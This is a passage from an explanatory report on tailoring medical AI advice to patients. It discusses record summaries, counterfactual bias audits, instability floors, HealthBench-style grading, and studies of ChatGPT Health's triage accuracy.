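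The most instructive case is that of the 88-year-old woman whose latest blood pressure reading was 80/47. Given the summary, the model suggested that her tablets might be lowering her blood pressure too much, which the full notes ruled out, but it also told her to contact a doctor immediately or seek care that day. Given the full notes, it explained her history better but advised her to continue her doctor's plan of home readings and fluids, and to seek emergency care only if she had further symptoms such as faintness or chest pain. The answer based on the summary may have been safer, because her reading was very low for someone her age.

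A model may not use a fact even when it is in the patient's notes. One patient's full record mentioned a possible exposure to syphilis in an earlier year, but the model missed it when asked about the symptoms of syphilis.

These cases justify access to particular facts more than they justify collecting everything. The woman considering apixaban needs her creatinine result and weight to get the right dose, but Google's summary format has no place for either. Adding those two recent numbers would be enough, and her notes about a divorce or a period of depression would add nothing. A better design would start with a short summary and request further items when a question calls for them. It could also tell her which items it had used.

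*Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications* describes two common ways for such a system to find the right items. Keyword search works well for exact terms but often fails when relevance depends on context, so a search for "kidney function" might miss a line that reads "creatinine 1.6". Dense retrieval converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looks for similar lists, so it is more likely to find that line. Developers can combine the two methods, but the system may still miss something, so it should say when it could not find information it needed.

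Even a short summary can expose private information. In Google's experiment, one patient asked for an alternative to her epilepsy drug because it made her drowsy and she wanted to drink wine occasionally. Her summary listed Suboxone, a treatment for opioid dependence, and the sedative Xanax. This was probably the most private information in the summary, but it was also the most useful, because the model could warn her that the combination might explain her drowsiness and make alcohol more dangerous. Automatically removing sensitive items would have prevented that warning. A sensible rule is therefore to include only items relevant to the question, and to let the patient withhold any of them after learning what the model may miss without it.

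### Patients with little on record

Google's results come from patients with a lot of medical history. They had an average of eight chronic conditions, and the researchers deliberately included many who had phoned their care team with a medical question. People who rarely see a doctor are among those who could benefit most from a chatbot, but their records often contain little and so may help much less.

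Konigorski and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. A system has too little information about a new user to produce stable estimates, so it is least useful at the beginning. Patients may also be reluctant to share more data until they trust the system, but it cannot easily earn their trust without that data.

Some systems supplement a user's sparse history with information from other users' records, according to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review of statistical methods. One method represents how the user's responses differ from those of others who faced similar material. This can improve predictions, but in medicine it raises an objection also made to predicting patients' wishes from surveys, that the patient gets advice based on people who resemble her, presented as advice about her. It also uses other patients' data to answer her question,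 which they may not have expected when they shared it.

Another remedy is to train part of a model on whatever data the user has provided, but with too little data this can work worse than no tailoring. *Aplaud* (2026) tested such a method on two non-medical datasets. When the researchers cut each user's data to a tenth, accuracy fell from 68% to 63% on one dataset and from 79% to 69% on the other. In both cases, a comparison model without personal training was more accurate. The researchers suggest that learning from a few examples adds bias and randomness.

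A language model that reads a record in its prompt avoids that problem, since its weights don't change. It can still infer too much from an almost empty record. One of Google's summaries showed only that the patient was a 26-year-old man who took vitamin D. Because the record listed no illnesses, the model's answer included the line "your body likely manages nutrients efficiently". But the record may list none only because nobody has examined him. In such a case, the model should give general advice, label it as general, and include questions about the few facts that could change it, such as kidney disease or other medicines.

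## Audits that change only who the patient is

The summaries in Google's experiment included each patient's age, sex and race. Researchers use counterfactual audits to test whether such details change a model's advice. They take a patient case, change one attribute, such as race, and compare the answers. The symptoms and test results stay the same, so a consistent difference must come from the attribute. This difference isn't always a fault, because some attributes should change medical advice.

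### When identity should change advice

Age should change the estimate of stroke risk in atrial fibrillation. The Heart Foundation's scoring table gives one point for ages 65 to 74 and two points for 75 and older. If an audit changed the age of the woman considering apixaban from 81 to 60, her score should fall by two points, so a model that gave the same estimate for both ages would be wrong.

Experts have changed their minds about whether a patient's sex should count in estimating stroke risk. CHA2DS2-VASc, the score on which she has 4 points, includes one point for being a woman. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* (2024) traces that point to evidence from the early 2000s, and reports that women's extra risk shrank between 2007 and 2018 until it was no longer statistically significant. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guidelines introduced CHA2DS2-VA, a version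 without that point. According to *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke*, the guidelines recommend blood thinners at 2 points or more and let doctors consider them at 1, whatever the patient's sex.

On the new score the 81-year-old has 3 points, so the guidelines still recommend a blood thinner. The revision matters more for a 60-year-old woman whose only risk factor besides her sex is high blood pressure. She has 2 points on the old score, but on the new one she has 1, the same as a man in her position. If an audit finds that a model recommends the drug more firmly to her than to him, the model may simply be using the older score.

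The revision is still open to dispute. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* notes that it rests on expert consensus, and argues for taking sex into account. Its reasons are that women with atrial fibrillation have more strokes even after adjusting for other risk factors, and that doctors undertreat them. The experts' reasons for dropping the point included simplicity and the difficulty of applying it to transgender and non-binary patients. *Heart Failure and Atrial Fibrillation in Women* describes a middle position, in which being female raises the risk mainly at older ages.

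Dropping the point doesn't lower anyone's risk of stroke. The leaflet's figure of 55 strokes per 1,000 untreated patients is for patients with 4 points on the old score. If a model calculated 3 points on the new score and looked up 3 points in the leaflet, it would understate her risk.

A difference in advice is easiest to defend when the attribute affects the likely outcomes or what the patient can realistically do, or when the difference follows from what she has said she wants. A homeless patient may need a medicine that doesn't require refrigeration. A patient who asks for cheaper options should hear about them, but a model shouldn't assume that everyone with a low income wants fewer tests. Even when using an attribute improves prediction, people may still disagree about whether to use it, as they did over race in the equation for estimating kidney function.

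Some audits vary patient details that could justify a different answer alongside details that should not. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the urgency of children's emergency visits, then added one phrase about the patient to each case. Some phrases described insurance or race, while others mentioned a recent hospital stay for a related complaint, which could reasonably make a doctor more worried. The researchers told the models to ignore these details unless they directly changed the clinical urgency. One small model still changed its rating in 16.0% of comparisons, or 5.3% after the researchers had fine-tuned it for triage. Aljohani and colleagues warn against reading every change as bias. They also count changes towards less urgent care (under-triage, if the original rating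 was right) separately from changes towards more urgent care, since the two cause different harms.

### Emergency patients in 32 versions

In the best-known audit of medical advice, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, reports that the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations and "occasionally altered their decisions" even though the clinical details were identical.

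UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these weren't clinically necessary. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients. Mount Sinai adds that they more often advised low-income patients to have no further tests.

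Extra care can harm patients because invasive procedures carry risks, while a doctor who attributes chest pain to anxiety may miss a heart attack. A gap between rich and poor patients doesn't show which group got the wrong advice, because the rich patients may have had unnecessary scans. Finding out requires comparing the advice with good clinical practice, and UCSF reports that the differences didn't match what real doctors would recommend. Changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases but did not solve the problem.

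Some of the same researchers ran a smaller audit, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025). They gave ten models 100 cases of bowel and stomach complaints, each presented without a social label and then with each of 33 labels. The clearest differences were in referrals for mental health assessment. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for a Black homeless patient as for the unlabelled patient, 1.49 times as high for a low-income patient and 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman. If a model referred 20% of unlabelled patients, odds 1.5 times as high would mean referring about 27%.

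Comparing a labelled patient with an unlabelled one changes two things at once, because the label adds both a social detail and a particular identity. Any social detail might lead a model to treat social circumstances as relevant to the case. Comparing a homeless patient with one who has stable housing would avoid this. The cases also came from a single language model, although two gastroenterologists reviewed them.

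### Two patients, one place

The differences were much larger when a model had to choose between patients. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked a version of GPT-5 to allocate scarce help, such as an early specialist appointment, a place in a home monitoring programme or money from a hospital charity. They created 8,748 patient profiles, one for every combination of eight attributes, and paired them off in each of seven scenarios, for 30,618 decisions in all. They told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

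If the model had ignored the attributes, each patient would have had a 50% chance of being chosen, averaged over both orders of presentation. The table shows how much one attribute changed that chance.

| Attribute | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 |
| Black | White | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | +12.8 |
| Non-binary | Man | +10.0 |
| Woman | Man | +6.8 |
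| Unemployed | Hourly service job | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −8.9 |
| Major donor | Not a donor | −18.0 |
| Friend of the institution's leadership | No connection | −19.4 |
| High-status job | Hourly service job | −19.5 |

Hospitals have often given wealthy and well-connected patients special treatment, and here the model did the reverse. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to helping the worst off, might defend some of this because it favours patients from groups that medicine has treated badly. But the model also slightly disfavoured unemployed patients, so its choices didn't consistently fit that principle. And a hospital that wants to favour disadvantaged patients should do so openly, so that people can challenge the policy.

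Other differences depend on the scenario. A chief executive probably needs a charity's money less than an equally ill cleaner does, and the penalty for high-status jobs was largest in the charity scenario. The penalty at age 90 is harder to justify. Age belongs in a stroke estimate because it predicts strokes, but here the prompt had already stated that both patients would benefit equally. The remaining argument is a moral one, that younger people have had less chance to live a full life, and many people reject it.

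The design probably exaggerates all of these effects. The model could not call the patients' claims equal, suggest a lottery or leave the decision to a person, so an irrelevant detail could become the tiebreaker. Even the order of the patients had a large effect, with the model choosing the first one in 76.6% of decisions. Gandhi and Balas also tested only one model on one day. Their results are a good reason not to let a model ration care, but they are weaker evidence of what it would tell a patient who asks about herself.

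### An audit that found almost nothing

In November 2026, a large audit of pain treatment produced results in the opposite direction. Doctors in the United States have undertreated pain in Black and other minority patients for decades, which gives reason to expect similar bias in models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested for it with four models and six cases of acute pain, then extended the audit to 24 configurations of 17 models. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as reasoning mode on or off. Most configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a collection that a clinical expert wrote in 2021.

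Each patient was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. Half of the audit stated the patient's race and sex, and the other half suggested race through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews compared every group with White men.

With 1,386 comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a statistical correction. Twenty-five comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level before the correction, and none were after it. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction, which allowed only for the other comparisons within the same test of one configuration. All six favoured Black patients. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black patients about ten percentage points more often than to White men.

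A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there is no difference or that there are too few data to detect one. Young and Matthews therefore also calculated how large a difference their data could rule out. For pain ratings, they ruled out a gap of more than a quarter of a point in all but one of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons. The results for opioids are less precise.

| Decision in the Q-Pain cases | Gap over 5 points ruled out | Gap over 10 points ruled out | Gap ruled out in every comparison |
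|---|---|---|---|
| Offering an opioid | 170 of 238 | 229 of 238 | Over 16.3 points |
| Giving the high dose | 118 of 238 | 222 of 238 | Over 15.7 points |

The original six cases could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Those cases alone could therefore have missed a gap as large as the one in a study of emergency departments that Young and Matthews cite, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid despite similar pain scores. The Q-Pain cases rule out a gap of that size for most comparisons, but not all.

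Q-Pain is also a limited test of opioid decisions. The expert recommends a low dose of an opioid in all 50 cases, so the collection cannot show whether models give some groups opioids they don't need. Bias is also more likely to show up when the decision is close, and many of these cases seem to have been too easy. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered them offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time.

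The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. When the patient was a White man, one small model recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Gemma 3 12B recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when run through an online service than when run as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. Such a gap can be unfair to patients who had no say in which system their hospital bought, even though it is not discrimination.

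### Why the results clash

Improvement in the models could explain part of the disagreement. Q-Pain found differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were released before developers routinely fine-tuned models on human preferences. But in 2024 another team found no effect of race or sex on GPT-4's and Gemini's opioid recommendations in 40 real cases, so the null result for pain isn't new. And the version of GPT-5 that strongly favoured minority patients is newer than several of the models in the pain audit.

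The tasks and patient attributes also differed. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while some of the clearest differences in Omar and colleagues' audit involved housing, income and sexual or gender identity. This explanation fits an emergency triage audit that Young and Matthews cite, in which homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Omar and colleagues found differences for Black patients too.

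Results can differ even for similar tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Qwen, a Chinese model, suggested that women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews found no reliable sex difference in the Qwen models they tested. The model version or the wording of the task could explain the difference.

A model may have learned to be careful when a prompt labels a patient Black, but not when a name such as Jamal Washington implies it. In the pain audit, race had slightly less effect through names than through labels, so such caution can't explain why the labels had so little effect. But names can create false findings. Gemma 3 appeared to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than White men's, and almost all of this difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his,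 but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit with one name per group could have mistaken the effect of a single name for a bias against White men.

The answer format may also affect the results. In the pain audit, models filled in a few fixed fields and gave a one-sentence explanation, which the researchers did not analyse. With more space, a model might recommend the same drug for two patients but describe one as exaggerating. GPT-5's answers in the allocation audit were just as restricted, though, so short answers don't always hide differences. A more important difference between the audits is that the allocation audit made the model rank two patients, while the pain audit had models rate each patient alone. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as changing the applicant's identity did.

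Forced choice is therefore the most likely reason for the large effects in the allocation audit. The wider range of patients and decisions seems more important in explaining Omar and colleagues' results, as does the amount of data, since 1.7 million answers can reveal differences that 50 cases would miss. Running the same models on both sets of cases would settle much of this.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

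Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the patient's identity changes. An audit by Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed the triage decisions of five commercial models 9.9% to 43.8% of the time. These figures mean little without each model's instability floor, the rate at which it changes its answer when nothing about the patient changes.

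*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the floor by running 16 cases up to ten times each through six models, which made a series of decisions about each patient. Two runs of the same case disagreed 2.5% of the time for the most stable model and 23.7% for the least stable. Claude Haiku 4.5's runs disagreed 2.2% of the time on whether to send a patient to intensive care and 17.9% on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs. The second rate may be high partly because the instructions never defined caution.

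If a model recommends an opioid for a given case with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree when only one of them recommends it. Either run could be the one that does, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the floor is 2*p*(1 − *p*). It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when *p* is 0.5.

Now suppose the probability is *p* for one identity and *q* for another. The expected flip rate between them is:

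*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

The average of their two floors is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*²

The expected flip rate exceeds the average floor by *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, which equals (*p* − *q*)², the square of the difference between the two probabilities.

A small bias barely raises the flip rate, because the increase is the square of the difference between the two groups' probabilities. Suppose a model recommends an opioid to men with probability 0.30 and to women with probability 0.40. Two independent runs of the same prompt would disagree at a rate of 0.42 for men and 0.48 for women, which gives an average floor of 0.45. When the patient's sex changes between runs, the expected flip rate is 0.46, only one percentage point higher, even though the bias affects one patient in ten.

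An auditor who measures the floor for only one group can be misled further. The flip rate of 0.46 looks four points too high against the men's floor of 0.42. It looks two points too low against the women's floor of 0.48, as if changing the patient's sex had made the model more consistent.

The bias becomes obvious when the auditor counts how many answers flip in each direction. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 cases with these probabilities, each run once with the patient described as a man and once as a woman.

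| Opioid for the man | Opioid for the woman | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 120 |
| Yes | No | 180 |
| No | Yes | 280 |
| No | No | 420 |

The 460 flips are only ten more than expected from the average floor, a difference chance alone could easily produce. But without bias, about 230 flips should go in each direction, and a split of 280 to 180 would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 audits. McNemar's test, a standard statistical method, makes this comparison and needs only one run per patient.

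Testing whether a model's advice shifts in one direction overall can miss biases that cancel out. For example, a model might recommend more opioids for women with back pain and fewer for women with broken bones. Auditors can find such patterns by analysing each kind of case separately or by running every case many times for each identity.

In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity typically altered answers only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt did. By the calculations above, a seven-point difference between groups in the rate of yes answers to a yes-or-no decision would produce the same excess, because 0.07 squared is about 0.005, so the small excess is not proof of fairness. The audit's direct comparison of average ratings and opioid rates between groups is better evidence.

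Instability doesn't explain Omar and colleagues' findings either. Random flips make individual answers less reliable, but they don't consistently raise or lower one group's average. When the team reran 100 of its cases five times, the overall results did not differ significantly between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that overall rates can stay the same while many individual answers change. The rerun therefore supports the group comparisons but doesn't show that a given patient would get the same advice twice.

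Developers can reduce the instability. Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero eliminated disagreement between runs in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model they used through an online service still sometimes gave different answers across runs. Taking the majority answer from five runs reduced Claude Haiku's instability by 39%. Neither method makes the answer more accurate, and a model that gives the same answer every time can still be biased.

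### What changing a label cannot detect

A counterfactual audit keeps everything about the patient the same except the group label. Real patients from different groups also differ in what their records contain, how they describe their symptoms and what care they can get, so a model can pass the audit and still serve some groups worse than others.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) lists three well-documented failures of medical AI, including an American algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients. The algorithm used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. An audit that changed only the race in a patient's file would have missed the problem, because the past spending, and therefore the score, would have stayed the same.

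The sparse records of patients who rarely see a doctor pose a similar problem for language models, because changing the race on such a record doesn't fill its gaps. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which stigmatising language in patients' notes led models to recommend less aggressive treatment. If clinicians use such language more often about some groups, the model will treat those groups worse even if it ignores race.

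Most audits also test language unrealistically. Aljohani and colleagues added a line saying the patient needed an interpreter, but still described the symptoms in a professional's fluent English. Someone typing to a chatbot in her second language might leave out a detail or choose a word that makes her pain sound milder. Young and Matthews tested only English and did not vary dialect, although other researchers have found that dialect alone can lead language models to make racist decisions. To test this properly, researchers would have to collect patients' own messages in different languages and dialects, because changing a label cannot reproduce how patients write.

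Access to care raises a different difficulty, because identical advice can be unfair when patients' access differs. "See your cardiologist this week" is useful to the woman considering apixaban if she has a cardiologist. If she has no insurance and no regular doctor, she needs to know where she can get a creatinine test and what it will cost. An audit that counted every difference as bias would penalise a model for giving her that information. Auditors could avoid this by scoring the urgency of the advice separately from the practical plan, since only the plan should depend on her access to care.

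Patients also differ in how well they can use the answer. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou warns that AI could widen existing gaps between people of different ages, education, languages and incomes if nobody helps patients interpret risk figures and recognise when they need a human to confirm the advice. If two women read the same correct paragraph about strokes and bleeds but only one understands it, the audit will record no difference.

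## Safety tests with simulated patients

The same advice may be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. A grader can notice this only by knowing who the patients are, but in most tests of health advice, the grader sees only the conversation.

### How graders usually score health answers

*HealthBench* (2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known of these tests. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with a list of scoring criteria called a rubric. In total, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. For a message about chest pain, a rubric might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct points for a confident guess at the cause. A language model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the share of the available points the answer earns.

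GPT-4o scored 32% on HealthBench and OpenAI's o3 scored 60%. OpenAI later reported 67.2% for GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on. In April 2026 the company released a successor, HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. On the new test, the software company Vellum lists 63.4% for the newer GPT-6 Astra and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests contain different tasks, so these lower scores don't mean that models have got worse since GPT-5. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, also warns against comparing OpenAI's scores on the new test with those Anthropic publishes.

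The successor is less relevant to patients because it tests clinicians' work, which Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists as consultations, documentation and medical research. The original rewards models for asking about missing information and using what the user has said. But physicians wrote its criteria for conversations, so a rubric cannot account for anything the user left out. If a teenager recovering from anorexia asks for cheap ways to lose weight and doesn't mention her illness, the grader will judge the answer as it would for any other user.

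### Scoring an answer for a particular patient

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety ratings of a model's advice depend on knowing the user's circumstances. They put 24 health questions and 24 financial ones, all based on Reddit posts, to three models without any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, both with only the question and answer (context-blind) and with a profile of an invented user added (context-aware). Each profile gave 14 facts, such as age, income, health and family situation. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote the profiles to represent low, medium or high vulnerability.

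The table shows the average ratings for the health questions. Each row rates the same answers four times.

| Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The financial answers showed a similar fall for highly vulnerable users.

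One of the study's invented users is a 17-year-old who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia and finds that social media makes her feel worse about her body. The answer to her question recommended eating fewer calories than she burns, weighing herself once or twice a week, measuring her waist, and cutting another 150 to 200 calories a day if she stopped losing weight. Only the last line advised people with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional. The judge scored this answer 5 without her profile but 2 or 3 with it, because counting and measuring can trigger a relapse.

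Her case is convincing even without a score. The size of the average fall is less certain, mainly because no clinician checked the judge's ratings. Kempermann and colleagues take the similar results across models and subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But the same judge rated everything with the same instructions, so a bias in those instructions would also produce similar results.

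The context-aware instructions favoured lower scores. They let the judge score answers to highly vulnerable users one point lower than the scoring rules suggested, and the context-blind instructions had no such rule. Even if the judge took off that point every time, more than a point of the fall on health questions would remain. However, the context-aware instructions also told the judge to mark down generic safeguards, and a model with no information about the user could hardly offer any other kind. Giving the judge the context-aware instructions with the profile of an unremarkable user would show how much of the fall comes from the wording.

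The profiles are also closer to worst cases than to typical users. Their writers first described the risks that the client would face from unsafe advice on the subject, and highly vulnerable clients had to have several problems at once. The researchers then kept three profiles for each level and subject. The results show that an answer with a good average score can be bad for some users, but not how many.

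### Telling the judge and telling the model

Tailoring did not cause the fall from 5 to 3, because the models had no personal information to tailor their answers to. Only the judge received context about the users, which made the measurement more informative but did not change the advice. Giving personal information to the model can change the advice, as it did in the Google experiment with health records.

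In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to the user's question. They chose the facts using two rankings. Ten professionals per subject ranked the facts by importance for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per subject ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The table gives approximate scores for highly vulnerable users.

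| What the model knows | Judge without the profile | Judge with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 5 | 3 |
| The question and five facts | About 5 | Almost 4 |

Five facts made the answers safer for these users, but the context-aware judge still rated those answers about a point lower than the context-blind judge did. Who had ranked the facts made little difference, because the two groups' top-five lists on health subjects shared 4.5 facts on average.

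The remaining gap is partly due to how the researchers measured it. The figures seem to be average absolute differences, which would stay above zero even if the two judges gave the same scores on average. After five facts, the gap was 0.7 to 0.8 points for users with low vulnerability. For highly vulnerable users, it was 0.7 to 0.9 on financial questions but 1.3 to 1.4 on health questions. The evidence that five facts are not enough is therefore stronger for health questions than for financial ones.

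The experiment can't show why a gap remains on health. The models may have used the facts poorly, or the important fact may have been among the nine they didn't get. The judge was also allowed to deduct a point, which could keep a gap open however good the answer was. The profiles had no separate entry for medicines or for what the user wanted, so for the woman considering apixaban, they would have left out both her ibuprofen and her fear of bleeding.

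A low context-aware score indicates a risk to the patient, but the model isn't always at fault. Nobody had told the model about the teenager's anorexia, though it could still have put the warning about eating disorders first or asked about her health before giving her a plan. Kempermann and colleagues tested only single messages, so a model that asked a question would not have received a reply. Researchers have since applied the same kind of scoring to real conversations.

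### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The urgency of a patient's case is easier to grade than safety in general, because doctors can agree on the right answer in advance. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, within days of its launch. They wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians set the correct urgency for each of the 60 versions, accepting either of two neighbouring levels for half of them.

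Each vignette had 16 conditions, which combined four changes:

- the patient was Black, or the message did not mention race
- the patient was a man or a woman
- friends or family had played down the symptoms, or had not
- the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transport, or did not.

This produced 960 answers. The table covers the half of the vignettes with a single correct answer.

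| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The headline figure of 52% in the last row comes from 33 wrong answers about only two patients. One had worsening asthma, which accounted for 28 of the errors. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. In response to a reviewer, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including these answers would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often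 the product misses real emergencies, since both depend on which cases the researchers chose to write.

Giving ChatGPT Health test results improved its advice for minor complaints but may have worsened it in emergencies. Among patients who should have stayed at home, the share told to see a doctor fell from 95% to 34% when results were included. For the two emergencies, under-triage was 56% with results and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance. ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest how results might mislead it. In one case, it identified the patient's ketoacidosis but called the normal potassium and creatinine "reassuring" and advised care within 24 to 48 hours.

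The study's best-known figure after the 52% is an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of friends or family playing down the symptoms. It covers any change in the advice, towards more or less urgent care, and applies only to the vignettes with two acceptable answers. The advice in those vignettes changed in 13.3% of answers when someone had played the symptoms down and in 3.3% when nobody had, a fourfold difference. The odds ratio is larger because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same case. Of all 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 answers were less urgent than the physicians would accept. When there was one correct answer, playing down the symptoms had no significant effect on under-triage.

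Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect. But the odds ratio for under-triage of Black patients was 1.96 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 7.53), so the test could not rule out a large bias against them or a moderate one in their favour.

ChatGPT Health can also show a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results. It never appeared in ten of these 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no test results and in none when the message included normal results. The researcher Girish Nadkarni says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". Seven scenarios are too few to establish an inversion, and the researchers' reply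 to reviewers describes no systematic relationship between the alerts and severity. But a warning that disappears because of irrelevant test results is a serious fault in a product that invites users to connect their records.

The study did not test ChatGPT Health with connected medical records. Its supplement says that each answer came from a new conversation with default settings, and doesn't mention connected records. The prompt also told ChatGPT Health to base its answer "only on the information in this message". A record of earlier asthma admissions might have made the advice more urgent, and a record full of normal results might have made it less urgent.

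### Whether the format caused the errors

The prompt also required the system to choose one of four letters, A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

A reviewer had made a similar point before publication and suggested letting the system answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed choices make the scoring reproducible and leave less room for interpretation. They acknowledged that the restriction was a limitation but had not tried other prompts. They also argued that their tidy vignettes probably gave a lower bound on the error rate, because real patients leave things out.

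Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the evaluation format affects results in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested other models. Their first experiment used 17 new cases, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models chose the right urgency 63.6% of the time under rules like the original ones, and 70.1% of the time when they received patient-style messages and could answer freely. The difference was much larger for one asthma case, where the researchers changed only the form of the answer.

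| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The latest version, from October 2026, withdraws that as a general claim because a second experiment suggested the opposite. In that experiment, the researchers gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, gender, friends' opinions and barriers to care. They compared the original wording with patient-style rewrites that kept every fact, and compared answers restricted to a letter with free-text answers. Two models acting as judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

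| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

In this experiment, requiring the models to answer with a letter made them look better. The emergency column again covers only four vignettes about two patients, but the free-text answers explain much of the difference. Every answer that counted as under-triage was graded as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or checking was impossible. The scale has no letter for "today", so the judges had to choose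 between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". They usually chose the second because they were told to grade the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

Among the free-text answers to patient-style messages, 60% made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. These percentages are approximate because they come from keyword searches.

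The experiment shows that the same models can under-triage 17% or 50% of the same emergencies, depending on how researchers ask the question and score the answer. It can't show that the models gave the same advice in both formats, because each format produced a new answer. Being forced to choose may have made some models more cautious.

### What survives of the ChatGPT Health findings

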